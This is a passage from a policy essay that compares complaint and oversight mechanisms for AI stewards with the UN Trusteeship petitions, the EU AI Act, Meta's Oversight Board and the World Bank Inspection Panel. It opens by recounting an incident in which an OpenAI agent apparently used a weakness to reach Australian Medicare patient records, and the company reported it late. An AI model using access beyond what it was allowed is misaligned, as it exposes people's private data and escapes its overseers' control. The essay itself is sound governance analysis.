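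Even the reassurance about patient records came from OpenAI's own review. Australian officials confirmed that the weakness existed, but that doesn't establish everything the agent did with it. The fullest public account came months later, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents.

A right to complain therefore needs a duty to notify, with a time limit. The European Union amendments require providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office to report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to a national authority. They don't settle who tells the people affected. Judging by the wording, the duty might also not cover an internal agent that its developer has not put on the market. EU data protection law is a better model. If a breach of personal data is likely to put people at risk, the organisation must tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it. If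 the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the Medicare incident to send its email.

### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The later institution most like the petition system is probably the World Bank Inspection Panel. The Bank lends money to governments for projects such as dams and roads. Its executive directors, who represent its member governments, created the Panel in 1993 after protests over a dam on the Narmada river in India. The Panel's three members cannot have worked for the Bank in the two years before their appointment, and cannot work for it afterwards.

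Two or more people who believe that the Bank has harmed them by breaking its own policies can write to the Panel directly, though they must first raise the matter with Bank staff. They can ask the Panel to keep their names confidential. The Bank's management has 21 working days to respond, and the Panel then has 21 more to judge whether the complaint qualifies. If the directors approve an investigation, the Panel visits the area, interviews people and writes its own findings. Management then proposes remedies for the directors to decide on.

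| Question | Trusteeship Council | EU AI Act | Meta's Oversight Board | Inspection Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people complain without the steward? | Yes | Yes | After an appeal to Meta | After raising it with the Bank |
| Who sorts? | UN staff and committees of governments | The regulator | The Board | The Panel |
| Who supplies the facts? | Mostly the governing state | The company, with inspections possible | Mostly Meta | Both sides and the Panel's own visits |
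| Who votes? | Governments, including the accused | The regulator | Board members | Governments, including the borrower |
| What deadline runs? | Three months for the government's reply | None for individual complaints to the AI Office | About 90 days for a chosen case | 21 working days at each early stage |
| Who checks the result? | Mostly the governing state | The regulator, with fines | The Board follows Meta's own reports | Mostly the Bank's management |
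| Are complainants protected? | Names withheld on request, rarely used | Whistleblowers | Names left out of decisions | Names withheld on request |

The World Bank Inspection Panel's main advance over the Trusteeship Council is in establishing the facts. In 2007 people at Jale, on the Albanian coast, complained to the Panel that the authorities had demolished homes in connection with a Bank project. The Panel found that Bank staff had wrongly told the directors that Albania had promised to hold off demolitions. The Bank's president, Robert Zoellick, called the Bank's record on the project "appalling". The Trusteeship Council received a similarly misleading account of the Meru eviction, but had nobody in Tanganyika who could correct it.

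The evidence on remedies is more mixed. The Panel cannot award compensation or stop a project, so complainants depend on what the Bank is willing to do with its money. In Phnom Penh, families who were losing their homes around Boeung Kak lake complained in 2009. The Panel upheld much of their case, and the Bank stopped new lending to Cambodia. In 2011 the government set aside land for the families still there, but most of the others had already left. In 2000 a critical report on a plan to resettle poor farmers on land used by Tibetans and Mongolians in western China led China to withdraw its loan request. China said it would go ahead with its own money, so the complaint ended the Bank's part in the scheme but not necessarily the scheme itself.

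The finding helped in Phnom Penh because the Bank had something to withhold, but it lost its force in China because the government no longer needed the loan. This suggests that an independent investigator of AI complaints would need to report to somebody who could deny the steward something it wanted, such as access to a market. EU regulators can do this by taking an AI system off sale. A panel that reported only to the company's management would have much less effect.

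The Panel also received fewer than 200 complaints in its first thirty years. The small number allowed it to investigate carefully, but its record is little help in judging how well the same method would work for a popular AI product.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI company does not govern a territory, so it cannot imprison people who complain about it or burn their houses, as petitioners said officials did. Complaining about an AI steward is usually less risky, unless the steward is itself a government. A dissatisfied user can also often switch to a competitor.

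But leaving does not help people who never chose the service. Australians insured by Medicare had an interest in what OpenAI's agent opened, whether or not they were OpenAI customers. A job applicant cannot choose which software an employer uses. These people resemble the petitioners more closely than paying users do.

The volume of complaints is a more serious difficulty. The UN's Classification Committee took about two years over its 13,639 papers, and an AI company with hundreds of millions of users could receive that many complaints in a day. Any channel will have to group them, probably with AI. The petition record supports a modest precaution. The steward should not make the final decision on which complaints are merely general, and somebody independent should regularly check a sample of those set aside.

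Courts may serve many people better than any complaints body. A judge can order payment and can make a company hand over evidence that a petitioner could never see. A new EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to obtain such evidence. It covers harms like injury and property damage, so it leaves out many unfair decisions. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, and any one person may not find it worth suing over a harm spread thinly across a million people.

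If an international body ever controlled advanced AI, people might not be able to sue it. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that international organisations do not have complete immunity, in a case that Indian villagers brought against the World Bank's private lending arm over a coal plant. The villagers still lost later, because the conduct they complained of mostly took place in India. People in the steward's own country can at least vote for the legislators who regulate it, but people abroad cannot, so a complaints channel may matter most to them.
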